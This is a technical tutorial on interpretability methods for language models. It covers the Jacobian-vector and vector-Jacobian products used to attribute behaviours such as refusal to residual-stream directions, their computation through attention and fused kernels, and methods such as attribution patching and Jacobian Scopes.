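# Attributing model behaviour to internal directions with Jacobian-vector products, and how accurate the tangents must be

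## Directions, suffixes and derivatives

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing long vectors of numbers through dozens of layers. Interpretability research tries to find out which of those numbers produce a given behaviour, such as a refusal. One way is to pick a direction in the space of internal states, push the state along it, and measure how far the behaviour moves. Derivatives can estimate the result without the push. The Jacobian-vector product is the first-order response of a network's output to a movement of its internal state. Researchers use it, along with the vector-Jacobian product computed by backpropagation, to rank directions by how much a behaviour depends on them. Both products describe very small movements exactly but larger ones only approximately, and how much that matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim.

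### The residual stream and the cut

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this vector is computed. An embedding turns the token into a starting vector. Each layer then takes a linear projection of the vector, computes an output from it, and adds that output back to the vector. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

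After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This produces the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Now cut the network at some layer. The part before the cut is the prefix, and it takes the prompt to an activation $h$, the value of the residual stream at one position. The part after the cut is the suffix. It takes $h$ to the logits $z$. If the residual stream has $d$ entries and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the suffix is a function

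$$f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^{|V|}, \qquad z = f(h).$$

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examined Llama and OLMo models of width $d = 4{,}096$ and a Gemma model of width 2,560.

The notation $f(h)$ omits the rest of the prompt. Later attention layers also read the other token positions, so $f$ is a function of $h$ alone only if one holds the activations at those positions fixed at the cut. A different prompt gives a different $f$, even with the same weights. Attention can also carry a change in $h$ to later positions, so Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, follow a perturbation at position $t$ to every position from $t$ onwards. The logits $z$ can be those at the same position or a later one, and anyone reporting an attribution has to state which.

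### Where directions come from

A direction is a vector $v$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space that contains the activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since rotating it and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept could therefore lie along a combination of all the coordinates just as well as along a single one, so we use arbitrary vectors and not only the $d$ coordinates.

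The simplest way to find such a combination is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on texts that don't express a concept from the average on texts that do. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this for 50 concepts, with GPT-4.1-mini writing both kinds of text as continuations of 304 open-ended prefixes. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the same two sets of activations apart, and its weight vector serves as the direction. Sparse autoencoders need no labelled concept. They learn a large dictionary of vectors and rebuild each activation from a few of them, and researchers treat each dictionary vector as a candidate feature.

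None of these recipes tests whether the suffix uses the direction it finds, yet attribution is about a direction's effect on the output. A probe can pick up something that only accompanies the concept in the data, so detecting a concept doesn't guarantee such an effect. Shafran and Geva measured how strongly a small step of fixed length along each kind of direction spreads the logits apart, weighting tokens by their current probability. Difference-of-means directions did this 90.4% more strongly than random directions. Probe directions did it only 37.6% more strongly than random, even though they are fitted specifically to find the concept.

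### Turning a behaviour into a number

Before asking what drives a behaviour such as refusal, we must choose a readout, a single number that represents the behaviour, because the behaviour itself cannot be differentiated. The suffix returns a vector of logits, and applying the readout to that vector gives a scalar function of the activation, $m(h)$.

The usual measure of behaviour is the difference between two tokens' logits, such as the correct name's minus a wrong one's. Another is the log-probability of a single token. Shafran and Geva use the total probability of a set of tokens, $r_c^\top p$, where $p$ is the output distribution and $r_c$ is a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses concept $c$ and a 0 elsewhere. For refusal, the set would contain tokens such as "cannot" and "won't".

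The choice of readout can change the attribution, which explains the behaviour only as far as the readout tracks it. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so a push that raises every logit by 2 doesn't change the behaviour. The logit of "cannot" would still rise by 2, but the difference between it and another logit would stay the same. Probability mass changes little when the concept is nearly absent, because a token with a tiny probability needs a larger shift in its logit to gain the same amount of probability. It also changes little when the concept already dominates the distribution, and it doesn't count refusals that open with words outside the chosen set.

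Some behavioural endpoints have no usable derivative. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives ratings of behaviour and the outcomes of tool calls as examples. For these, we can only measure the response to an actual intervention.

### The finite effect

That response is also what the derivative tries to estimate when a derivative exists. Move the activation by a displacement $\delta$, run the suffix again, and record the change in the readout:

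$$\Delta = m(h+\delta) - m(h).$$

This is the finite effect. The common interventions differ mainly in how they choose $\delta$.

Activation patching takes the displacement from a second prompt. The experimenter runs the model on two matched inputs, such as the same sentence with a different name in each, and copies the activation at the cut from one run into the other. The displacement is the difference between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats activation patching as the reference measurement for judging estimates that take less compute. The same operation works on an attention head or a single neuron.

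Steering sets $\delta = \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ a chosen strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. For a unit vector $v$, it replaces $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)v$ (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026). Ablation is therefore also a step along $v$, but the current activation determines its length and sign. Ablating the same direction can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another because the second activation has no component along $v$.

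A finite effect holds only for the displacement at which it was measured. Doubling $\alpha$ need not double $\Delta$, and a direction that raises the readout at one strength may lower it at another. Measuring finite effects also takes a lot of compute, since each candidate direction needs its own run of the suffix. Testing every coordinate of the residual stream at every layer of a 32-layer model of width 4,096 takes 131,072 runs for a single token position of one prompt.

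### The Jacobian and its two products

The derivative replaces most of those runs with one computation. The Jacobian of the suffix at $h$ is the matrix $J$ of all its first derivatives. It has $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which logit $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ of the activation grows. Radul, Paszke and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Linearize Once*, define it through the expansion

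$$f(h+v) = f(h) + Jv + o(\lVert v\rVert),$$

where the last term stands for a leftover that shrinks faster than the length of $v$. Replacing the suffix by its linear approximation means keeping the first two terms and dropping the leftover.

A tangent is a first-order change. At the cut, the tangent is the direction $v$, with $d$ entries. At the output it is $Jv$, with $|V|$ entries, one for the rate of change of each logit. The operation that takes $h$ and $v$ to $Jv$ is the Jacobian-vector product, or JVP. $Jv$ equals the limit of $(f(h+\varepsilon v)-f(h))/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that $v$ need not be a single vector, so here one tangent can describe a simultaneous movement at several token positions.

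The Jacobian-vector product is linear in $v$, so doubling a direction's length doubles its tangent. Comparing directions therefore means little until their lengths are fixed. For this reason, Shafran and Geva scale directions to unit length when they compare one kind with another.

Most directions appear to have almost no effect on the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) calls a direction causally inert in the limiting case where $Jv=0$, so that no logit changes to first order. Shafran and Geva computed an effective number of directions to which the output is sensitive, giving weaker directions proportionally less weight. The median was 23.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 47.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B in between. That is about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and the sensitive directions change with the context.

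The second product runs the other way. A cotangent is a sensitivity. At the output it is a vector $u$ with $|V|$ entries, each saying how much the readout changes per unit change in one logit. For a logit difference, $u$ has a 1 at the first token, a −1 at the second, and zeros everywhere else. The vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, is $u^\top J$. It has $d$ entries and is the gradient of the readout with respect to the activation. (Other literature calls the two products the pushforward and the pullback, or Rop and Lop, as in Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks*.)

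The two products meet in a single number:

$$u^\top (Jv) = (u^\top J)\,v.$$

The attribution score of a direction $v$ is the first-order change in the readout when the activation moves along $v$. One can compute it by pushing $v$ forward and then applying the readout, or by pulling the readout back and then taking its dot product with $v$. The two methods give the same score in exact arithmetic.

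JVPs and VJPs differ in what else they return. A JVP shows how every output responds to one direction, so someone checking a single steering vector for side effects can see the response of the whole vocabulary and choose the readout afterwards. A VJP shows how one readout responds to every direction, so someone with ten thousand autoencoder features and one logit difference can compute the gradient once and then take one dot product per feature. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library that implements both, a JVP with a single 1 in $v$ returns one column of $J$, and a VJP with a single 1 in $u$ returns one row. Hardly anyone needs the full matrix, which would have about 410 million entries for one position in one prompt, given 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

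### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the suffix returns two logits, $z_1 = 4\tanh(h_1)$ and $z_2 = -h_2$. The function tanh rises steeply around zero and flattens out towards 1, much as many components of a real network saturate. Let the readout be the logit difference $z_1 - z_2$, which gives

$$m(h) = 4\tanh(h_1) + h_2.$$

At the activation $h=(1,0)$ the derivative of $4\tanh(h_1)$ is $4(1-\tanh^2 1)\approx 1.68$, and the Jacobian is

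$$J \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.68 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A JVP along the first axis, $v=(1,0)$, returns $(1.68,\,0)$, so the first logit rises and the second does not change. A JVP along the second axis returns $(0,\,-1)$. The cotangent of the readout is $u=(1,-1)$, and one VJP returns $u^\top J \approx (1.68,\,1.00)$, which contains the scores of both axes. The score of any other direction is its dot product with this vector. For the unit vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the score is $0.6\times1.68+0.8\times1.00\approx1.81$. Pushing the unit vector forward to $(1.01,\,-0.80)$ and subtracting the second logit's change from the first's gives the same result.

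The tangent score is about 1.68 for the first axis and 1.00 for the second, so the readout is more sensitive to the first at this point. Moving $h_1$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the readout by 0.156, slightly less than the tangent estimate of 0.168, while moving $h_2$ by 0.1 raises it by exactly 0.1. The first axis still has the larger effect at this step size, but a step of length one reverses the order.

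The scores also depend on the point at which they are computed. With the same suffix and direction, the first axis would score 4 at $h_1=0$ and about 0.28, well below the second axis, at $h_1=2$.

Step size, averaging and rounding can each introduce errors into an attribution computed this way. A finite step leaves the region where the linear approximation holds, and Erramilli's bound on the resulting error per unit of step grows in proportion to the step. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a Jacobian averaged over many prompts need not behave like the Jacobian of any one of them. Rounding makes the computed tangent differ from the exact one, because the computer stores each number to a limited precision.

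## Computing a Jacobian-vector product through the suffix

The suffix of a language model is a long chain of simple operations. By the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of theirs, $J = J_n \cdots J_2 J_1$, where $J_1$ belongs to the first operation after the cut. We never have to multiply these matrices together, because

$$Jv = J_n(\cdots J_2(J_1 v)).$$

Forward-mode automatic differentiation applies the Jacobians from right to left, so each step turns one vector into another. Every kind of operation in a transformer has a short formula for its step, so a program doesn't build even the individual Jacobians.

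### Carrying values and tangents together

Suppose the activation at the cut is $h+\alpha v$. Everything the model computes after the cut then depends on $\alpha$. For each such quantity $x$, forward mode keeps the value at $\alpha=0$ and the rate of change $\dot x = dx/d\alpha$ at the same point, which is the tangent of $x$. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the prefix on the prompt in the usual way and stop at the cut.
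2. Set $\dot h = v$ at the chosen token position and zero at every other position.
3. Pass the values and the tangents through the next operation together, and repeat until the end of the network.
4. Read off the logits $z$ and their tangent $\dot z = Jv$.

The zeros in step 2 are exact as long as the text stays the same, because the prefix computes the other positions' activations before the push. Positions before the chosen one keep zero tangents through to the output, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

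The program must compute values and tangents together because most tangent rules use both. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, describes computing the two "in lockstep" and notes that one forward pass yields the whole Jacobian-vector product. The program can discard each value-tangent pair once the next operation has used it, whereas backpropagation must keep a record of the computation. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025), which uses forward mode to draw samples from probability distributions, states that a forward-mode pass takes, in theory, about twice the time and twice the memory of evaluating the function once.

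### Linear layers, additions, norms and MLPs

A linear layer $y = Wx + b$ has the tangent rule

$$\dot y = W\dot x.$$

The bias drops out because it doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The same rule applies to the query, key and value projections and to the unembedding.

For a residual addition $y = x + g(x)$, the tangents also add: $\dot y = \dot x + \dot g$. The residual connection therefore carries $\dot x$ to the next layer unchanged, and the attention layer or MLP adds its response $\dot g$, which may be zero.

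Before attention or an MLP reads the residual stream, most current models rescale it with RMSNorm. This divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, $r$, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so $y = \gamma \odot x / r$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Leaving out the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero, the quotient rule gives

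$$\dot y = \frac{\gamma}{r} \odot \left(\dot x - \frac{x\cdot\dot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right).$$

The bracket removes the part of the tangent that points along $x$, so a tangent that only lengthens the residual stream vector has no first-order effect on the input to the next attention layer or MLP. The rest of the tangent shrinks by a factor of $r$, so a step of length one affects that layer less when the residual stream vector is large.

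The MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models are gated. They apply two matrices to the same input, giving $a_g = W_g x$ and $a_u = W_u x$, and use one result to scale the other: $y = W_d(\phi(a_g)\odot a_u)$, where $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the first-order response in order to compare steering with fine-tuning. In the notation used here it is

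$$\dot y = W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (W_g\dot x) + \phi(a_g)\odot (W_u\dot x)\big].$$

This is the product rule. The first term comes from the change in the gate and the second from the change in the value the gate multiplies. Take one hidden unit with $a_g = 1$ and $a_u = 2$, and let $\phi$ be SiLU, a common choice, with $\phi(a) = a/(1+e^{-a})$. The unit multiplies a change in $a_g$ by about 1.86 and a change in $a_u$ by about 0.73. If the push raises $a_g$ and lowers $a_u$, the two contributions partly cancel, and we can't tell which is larger without the current values of $a_g$ and $a_u$.

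### The attention tangent

An attention head compares each position's query with the keys of the positions it may read, then averages their values using the resulting probabilities. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and let $d_k$ be the width of the head. Then

$$S = QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV.$$

The softmax acts on each row of scores separately. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *Channel Match* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) give equivalent tangent rules for this computation, although one paper is about training language models and the other about generating 3D objects.

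The scores are a product of queries and keys, so

$$\dot S = (\dot Q K^\top + Q\dot K^\top)/\sqrt{d_k}.$$

For the softmax, it is easiest to start from the logarithm of a probability. In row $i$, $\log P_{ij} = S_{ij} - \log\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}$. The derivative of the left-hand side is $\dot P_{ij}/P_{ij}$. The derivative of the last term is the average score tangent, weighted by the current probabilities. Multiplying through by $P_{ij}$ gives

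$$\dot P_{ij} = P_{ij}\Big(\dot S_{ij} - \sum_k P_{ik}\dot S_{ik}\Big).$$

A position gains attention only if its score rises faster than this average. The gains and losses in each row sum to zero. The output is a product of probabilities and values, so

$$\dot O = \dot P V + P\dot V.$$

Chen and colleagues hold the attention mask fixed while differentiating. A masked position has probability zero and gets a zero tangent.

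Here is a small case. A token attends to two earlier positions with probability 0.5 each, and their values are the single numbers 1 and 3, so the output is 2. Suppose the push raises the first score at rate 1 and changes neither the second score nor the values. The average score tangent is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$. The probability tangents are $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$ and $0.5\times(0-0.5)=-0.25$, and the output tangent is

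$$0.25\times 1 - 0.25\times 3 = -0.5.$$

The output falls because attention moves towards the smaller value. Raising the first score by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.04996, compared with the 0.05 that the tangent predicts.

In a real model the value would usually change too. In the first attention layer after the cut, only the pushed position has nonzero tangents. The push can affect a later position by changing how much it attends to the pushed position and by changing the value at the pushed position. If the push also raised the first value at rate 1, the term $P\dot V$ would add $0.5\times1=0.5$, and the output tangent would be zero. An implementation that held the attention probabilities fixed would return 0.5 instead.

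### From logits to probabilities

The model's final step is also a softmax, so the same rule converts a logit tangent into a probability tangent. With $p$ for the output distribution,

$$\dot p = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\dot z, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \dot p_i = p_i\Big(\dot z_i - \sum_j p_j\dot z_j\Big).$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives the tangent of the log-probability, $\dot z_i - \sum_j p_j\dot z_j$.

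These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose "cannot" has probability 0.1 and its logit rises at rate 2, while no other logit moves. The probability-weighted average of the logit tangents is 0.2, so the log-probability rises at rate 1.8 and the probability at 0.18. If "cannot" starts with probability 0.001, the log-probability still rises at almost 2, but the probability rises at only 0.002. So a direction can have a large effect on the logit and a negligible effect on the probability at the same activation, even when the tangent is exact.

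The total probability of a concept's tokens, $r_c^\top p$, has the tangent $r_c^\top\dot p$. Shafran and Geva rewrite this tangent as the covariance between $r_c$ and $\dot z$, with each vocabulary entry weighted by its current probability. The score is positive only if the logits of the concept's tokens rise more than those of the other tokens the model was likely to produce.

Multiplying the matrix by $r_c$ also gives the cotangent $u$ at the logits, which is used to compute this readout with a vector-Jacobian product.

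### Effects on later tokens

A refusal is more than one token long. To generate it, the model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The sampling step has no useful derivative, because a tiny change in the logits either leaves the chosen token unchanged or switches it to another.

The usual way round this is to fix the continuation in advance. The researcher writes a continuation or lets the model generate one, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model over the whole text. This is teacher forcing. Since the tokens don't change, their embeddings have zero tangents, and the push reaches later positions only through attention. A single forward-mode pass returns the logit tangents at every position. To get the tangent of the log-probability of the whole continuation $y_1,\dots,y_T$, we add up the log-probability tangents of its tokens:

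$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\dot z_{k,y_k} - \sum_j p_{k,j}\,\dot z_{k,j}\Big).$$

Here $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the logits and probabilities the model would use to choose token $k$. Shafran and Geva similarly sum first-order effects on a concept's probability over later positions. They used a horizon of nine because the effect levelled off beyond that for most concepts.

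Teacher forcing omits the effect a direction has on later tokens by changing which earlier tokens the model samples. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the probability that the next token is a refusal word is 0.05 after "Sure" and 0.9 after "Sorry". Suppose also that a direction raises the logit of "Sorry" at rate 1 and doesn't affect the second token's distribution once the first is fixed. With the continuation held at "Sure", the tangent of the second-token readout is zero. In free generation, the probability of "Sorry" rises at rate $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, so the probability that the second token is a refusal word rises at rate $0.09\times(0.9-0.05)\approx0.077$.

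Chen and colleagues meet the same issue when differentiating with respect to a model's weights. Their derivation of the gradient for whole sampled sequences contains cross-token terms, which their method omits because it holds each token's preceding text fixed. For an activation, let $m_k$ be the readout at token $k$, and let $\dot\ell_j$ be the log-probability tangent of sampled token $j$. The full derivative is

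$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathbb{E}[m_k] = \mathbb{E}[\dot m_k] + \mathbb{E}\Big[m_k\sum_{j<k}\dot\ell_j\Big].$$

Teacher forcing on one continuation gives a single sample of $\dot m_k$ and ignores the second term. The same forward-mode pass gives the $\dot\ell_j$, so we could estimate that term too by averaging over many sampled continuations. Without the second term, a score supports claims about how likely the model is to produce a particular text, or a particular token after that text, but not about how often the model would refuse.

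### Why fused attention kernels need their own rule

A library such as PyTorch has a tangent rule for each built-in operation and applies the rules in sequence. If attention is written as ordinary matrix products and a softmax, forward mode works without further effort, but it uses a lot of memory. The score matrix has one entry for each pair of tokens, or 225 million entries per head at 15,000 tokens, and forward mode also stores a tangent for each entry.

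Most large models avoid such matrices by using FlashAttention, a GPU program (a kernel) that fuses the steps of attention. It works through the keys in blocks, keeps running sums, and never writes the full score matrix to the GPU's main memory. The library treats the kernel as a single operation and can't apply its rules to the steps inside. FlashAttention includes a rule for backpropagation, which training requires, but Yang and colleagues note that the stock version returns no tangent. Someone therefore has to write the rule for computing tangents by hand.

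It fits the same scheme well. Substituting $\dot P$ into the output tangent gives, for row $i$,

$$\dot O_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\dot V_j + \sum_j P_{ij}\dot S_{ij}V_j - \Big(\sum_j P_{ij}\dot S_{ij}\Big)O_i.$$

Every term is a sum over keys, so a kernel can accumulate it block by block. In the two-key example the sums are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and $0+0.5-0.5\times2$ again comes to −0.5. *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024), a paper on fast image generators whose training uses Jacobian-vector products, proposed an algorithm of this kind and presented it as the first known.

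Later implementations differ in how they obtain the probabilities. Yang and colleagues compute the output and its tangent in one pass. Their kernel tracks the largest score seen so far to keep the exponentials in range, and rescales all the running sums whenever a larger score appears. Chen and colleagues run FlashAttention first, keep its output and the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator, $L_i$, and then rebuild each block of probabilities as $\exp(S_{ij}-L_i)$.

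On an 80 GB GPU with 15,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues measured 454.4 milliseconds and 67.6 GB for ordinary PyTorch attention with forward mode, compared with 41.7 milliseconds and about 0.2 GB for their fused kernel. At 30,000 tokens, the length they used in practice, the ordinary version ran out of memory.

*Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) reports that an attention Jacobian-vector product usually takes about three times as much computation as the standard forward pass. Counting matrix products gives the same figure: attention needs two, $QK^\top$ and $PV$, and the tangent adds four more. The gap in running time can be larger because the standard forward pass has had years of tuning. Yang and colleagues timed FlashAttention without a tangent at 4.8 milliseconds, and their fused tangent kernel took almost nine times as long.

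Splitting a model across GPUs, like attention, can be an obstacle in software. Models too large for one GPU are often split with PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), but PyTorch's built-in function for Jacobian-vector products didn't support FSDP when *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) came out. The paper's implementation uses rewritten layers that accept tangents as extra inputs and return them as extra outputs. Chen and colleagues run their sharded model one layer at a time. They collect each layer's weights, pass the activations and tangents through, and then release the memory.

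### Two nested reverse passes

Backpropagation works in every deep learning library, and a trick turns it into a source of Jacobian-vector products. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe it as two nested vector-Jacobian products. The vector-Jacobian product $g(u) = J^\top u$ is a linear function of the cotangent $u$, so its derivative with respect to $u$ is $J^\top$ for any $u$. Backpropagating the vector $v$ through $g$ multiplies $v$ by the transpose of that derivative, which is $J$. In practice:

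1. Run the suffix forward and keep the record of operations that backpropagation needs.
2. Choose any $u$ (a vector of zeros will do), backpropagate it to get $J^\top u$, and record the operations of this backward pass too.
3. Take the dot product of $J^\top u$ with $v$ and differentiate it with respect to $u$. The result is $Jv$.

Using two reverse-mode products gives a result as exact as forward mode's, but the program has to hold the records of a forward pass and a backward pass in memory. It also takes more sequential steps. According to *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (2024), even one reverse-mode product needs twice as many sequential computations as forward mode.

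Reverse mode has had better software. In 2021, Balestriero and Baraniuk timed both methods on 13 architectures, mostly image networks, and two reverse passes were as fast as forward mode or faster on most of them. On ResNet50, two reverse passes took about a fifth less time. Forward mode ran out of memory on a recurrent network, while two reverse passes finished on most settings. The comparison predates fused attention and included no transformers, so it is weak evidence about today's language models.

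When the product is computed with two reverse passes, the second pass has to differentiate through the first. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *FlashBoB* that FlashAttention, which is fused, doesn't support this. Ordinary PyTorch attention does, but it works only for fairly short texts. In their test of one attention layer from GPT-2 Small, with a batch of four sequences, PyTorch ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU at 8,192 tokens, while their own kernel for the double backward pass reached 262,144.

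That kernel does more than a Jacobian-vector product requires. It returns gradients with respect to the queries, keys, values and the incoming cotangent of the attention output, because second-order training methods use all four. We need only the last, for which Givans and colleagues derive

$$PU_V + (P\odot H)V, \qquad H_{ij} = F_{ij} - \sum_k P_{ik}F_{ik}, \qquad F = (U_QK^\top + QU_K^\top)/\sqrt{d_k}.$$

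The second backward pass delivers the matrices $U_Q$, $U_K$ and $U_V$ to the attention layer. In our case these are the tangents $\dot Q$, $\dot K$ and $\dot V$, so the formula becomes $P\dot V + \dot P V$. This is the forward-mode rule, which the two reverse passes evaluate less directly.

### Finite differences

We can also skip derivatives and run the suffix twice:

$$Jv \approx \frac{f(h+\varepsilon v)-f(h)}{\varepsilon}.$$

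A central difference subtracts the output at $h-\varepsilon v$ from the output at $h+\varepsilon v$ and divides by $2\varepsilon$. It is usually more accurate for the same step, but it can't use the unperturbed run as a shared baseline for many directions. Both versions use no more memory than inference and work with any attention kernel. Erramilli stresses that gradients and interventions require different kinds of access to a model, and finite differences require only the ability to edit an activation and read the output. Their weakness is that accuracy depends on the step size, since a large $\varepsilon$ adds error from curvature and a small one lets rounding error dominate the difference.

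Networks that contain only linear layers and simple switches such as ReLU, which passes positive numbers and zeroes negative ones, avoid this trade-off because they are exactly linear as long as no switch flips. Balestriero and Baraniuk record the switches at $h$, freeze them, and run the frozen network on $v$ and on zero. The difference between the two outputs is $Jv$, with no step-size error, and they computed it about twice as fast, on average, as the next best method. This method doesn't work for a transformer, because its softmax and RMSNorm are curved everywhere.

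| | Forward mode | Two nested reverse passes | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes for one direction | One, carrying values and tangents | One forward and two backward | Two forward |
| Each further direction | One more tangent beside the same values | One more backward pass through the saved record | One more forward pass, or two for a central difference |
| Memory | About twice that of inference | Records of the forward and first backward passes | Same as inference |
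| Attention kernel | Needs a tangent rule | Needs a differentiable backward pass | Any |
| Accuracy | Exact up to rounding | Exact up to rounding | Depends on the step size |

For long prompts, forward mode with a fused tangent kernel is the best choice if such a kernel is available for the model. On short prompts, ordinary attention fits in memory, so either exact method works. Finite differences are still useful for testing a hand-written tangent rule, because omitting a term such as $P\dot V$ produces an error far too large for the step size to explain. The exact methods also have rounding errors, and *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) found much larger rounding errors in the gradients of fused low-precision kernels than in the gradients of ordinary attention.

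Scores for a readout fixed in advance need none of this, because a single backward pass returns $u^\top J$ and stock FlashAttention supports it. But some algorithms need both Jacobian-vector and vector-Jacobian products. Power iteration, for example, alternates between multiplying by $J$ and by $J^\top$ to find the directions with the strongest effect.

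## Attribution scores from a single prompt

The score $u^\top Jv$ grows with the length of $v$, so a researcher has to choose the lengths before comparing directions. Giving every direction the same length compares how sensitive the output is to each one. Setting each length to the distance the activation moved along that direction between two runs of the model estimates how much that movement changed the output. The two choices can rank the same directions differently.

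### Sensitivity and contribution

The sensitivity of the readout to a direction is its first-order change per unit of movement, which is $u^\top Jv$ with $v$ scaled to unit length. The contribution of a direction is the sensitivity multiplied by the displacement that actually occurred. If the activation moved from $h$ to $h+\delta$, and we write $\delta$ as a sum of unit directions $\sum_i c_i v_i$, the contribution of $v_i$ is

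$$c_i\,(u^\top Jv_i).$$

Take the readout $m(h)=4\tanh(h_1)+h_2$ again, at the activation $(1,0)$. Suppose a second prompt produces the activation $(1.1,\,0.5)$.

| | Sensitivity | Displacement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1.68 | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| Second axis | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The readout is more sensitive to the first axis, but the second axis accounts for three times as much of the difference between the prompts. The contributions add up to 0.668, close to the true difference of 0.656.

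Sensitivity is useful for choosing a direction to push along, but explaining why the model behaved differently on two prompts requires contributions, because a direction along which the activation didn't move can't explain the difference, however sensitive the readout is to it. A contribution also needs a reference, so it depends on which two activations are compared. If the second activation had been $(1.5,\,0)$, the second axis would have contributed nothing.

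Each coefficient $c_i$ is the dot product of $\delta$ with $v_i$ when the directions are perpendicular unit vectors. If the directions overlap, as the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder can, dot products count the shared part more than once. For example, if $\delta=(1,0)$ and the two directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the dot products are 1 and 0.6, although the first direction alone accounts for the whole displacement. With an autoencoder, one can instead use the change in each feature's activation as $c_i$ and keep the part of $\delta$ that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct as a separate term.

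### Attribution patching

Attribution patching computes contributions for the parts of a model, such as its attention heads or neurons. It estimates the result of activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another. If $a$ is the component's activation in the run being altered and $\delta$ is the difference between the two runs, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a m\cdot\delta.$$

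The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Backpropagate the readout through the run being altered, which gives the gradient at every component.
3. For each component, take the dot product of its gradient with its displacement.

Estimating the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Activation patching every head in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would take 1,024 runs for one pair of prompts. According to Zhang and Wang, researchers usually screen all the components with the estimates, then intervene directly on a short list. The estimates can be wrong, and Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear responses in the layers after the patched component.

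The score depends on which run we use to compute the gradient. In the example above, the first axis contributes 0.168 if we differentiate at $(1,0)$. If we start from the second prompt and differentiate at $(1.1,\,0.5)$, its contribution has magnitude 0.144. The true effect, 0.156, lies between the two.

Scores from different layers don't add up to a total either. Suppose a head in layer 5 affects a head in layer 10. The gradient at the earlier head includes the route through the later one, and the later head's displacement includes the earlier one's effect on it. Adding the two scores counts that route twice. Contributions do add up, to first order, if they are parts that sum to the residual stream's displacement at a single layer.

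### Jacobian Scopes

The cut can also go right at the start of the network, where the activations are the embeddings of the input tokens. An attribution there shows which words in the prompt a prediction depends on. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score tokens by sensitivity. Let $x_t$ be the embedding at position $t$, let $y$ be the vector that the unembedding turns into logits, and let $J_t=\partial y/\partial x_t$. The score is

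$$\lVert u^\top J_t\rVert,$$

where $u$ is a direction in the space of $y$. A step of length $\varepsilon$ in the token's embedding can move $y$ along $u$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times this score, to first order. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the token supports the prediction or opposes it. Backpropagating the single number $u^\top y$, with $u$ held constant, returns the scores of all the tokens in one pass. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069.

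Liu and colleagues propose three choices of $u$:

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen token, so $u^\top y$ is that token's logit.
- Temperature Scope uses $y$ itself, scaled to unit length. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the output distribution more sharply peaked, so the score measures influence on the model's confidence.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the output distribution the most.

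Fisher Scope is useful when many next words are acceptable, as in translation, because a score for one token's logit would explain an arbitrary choice among them.

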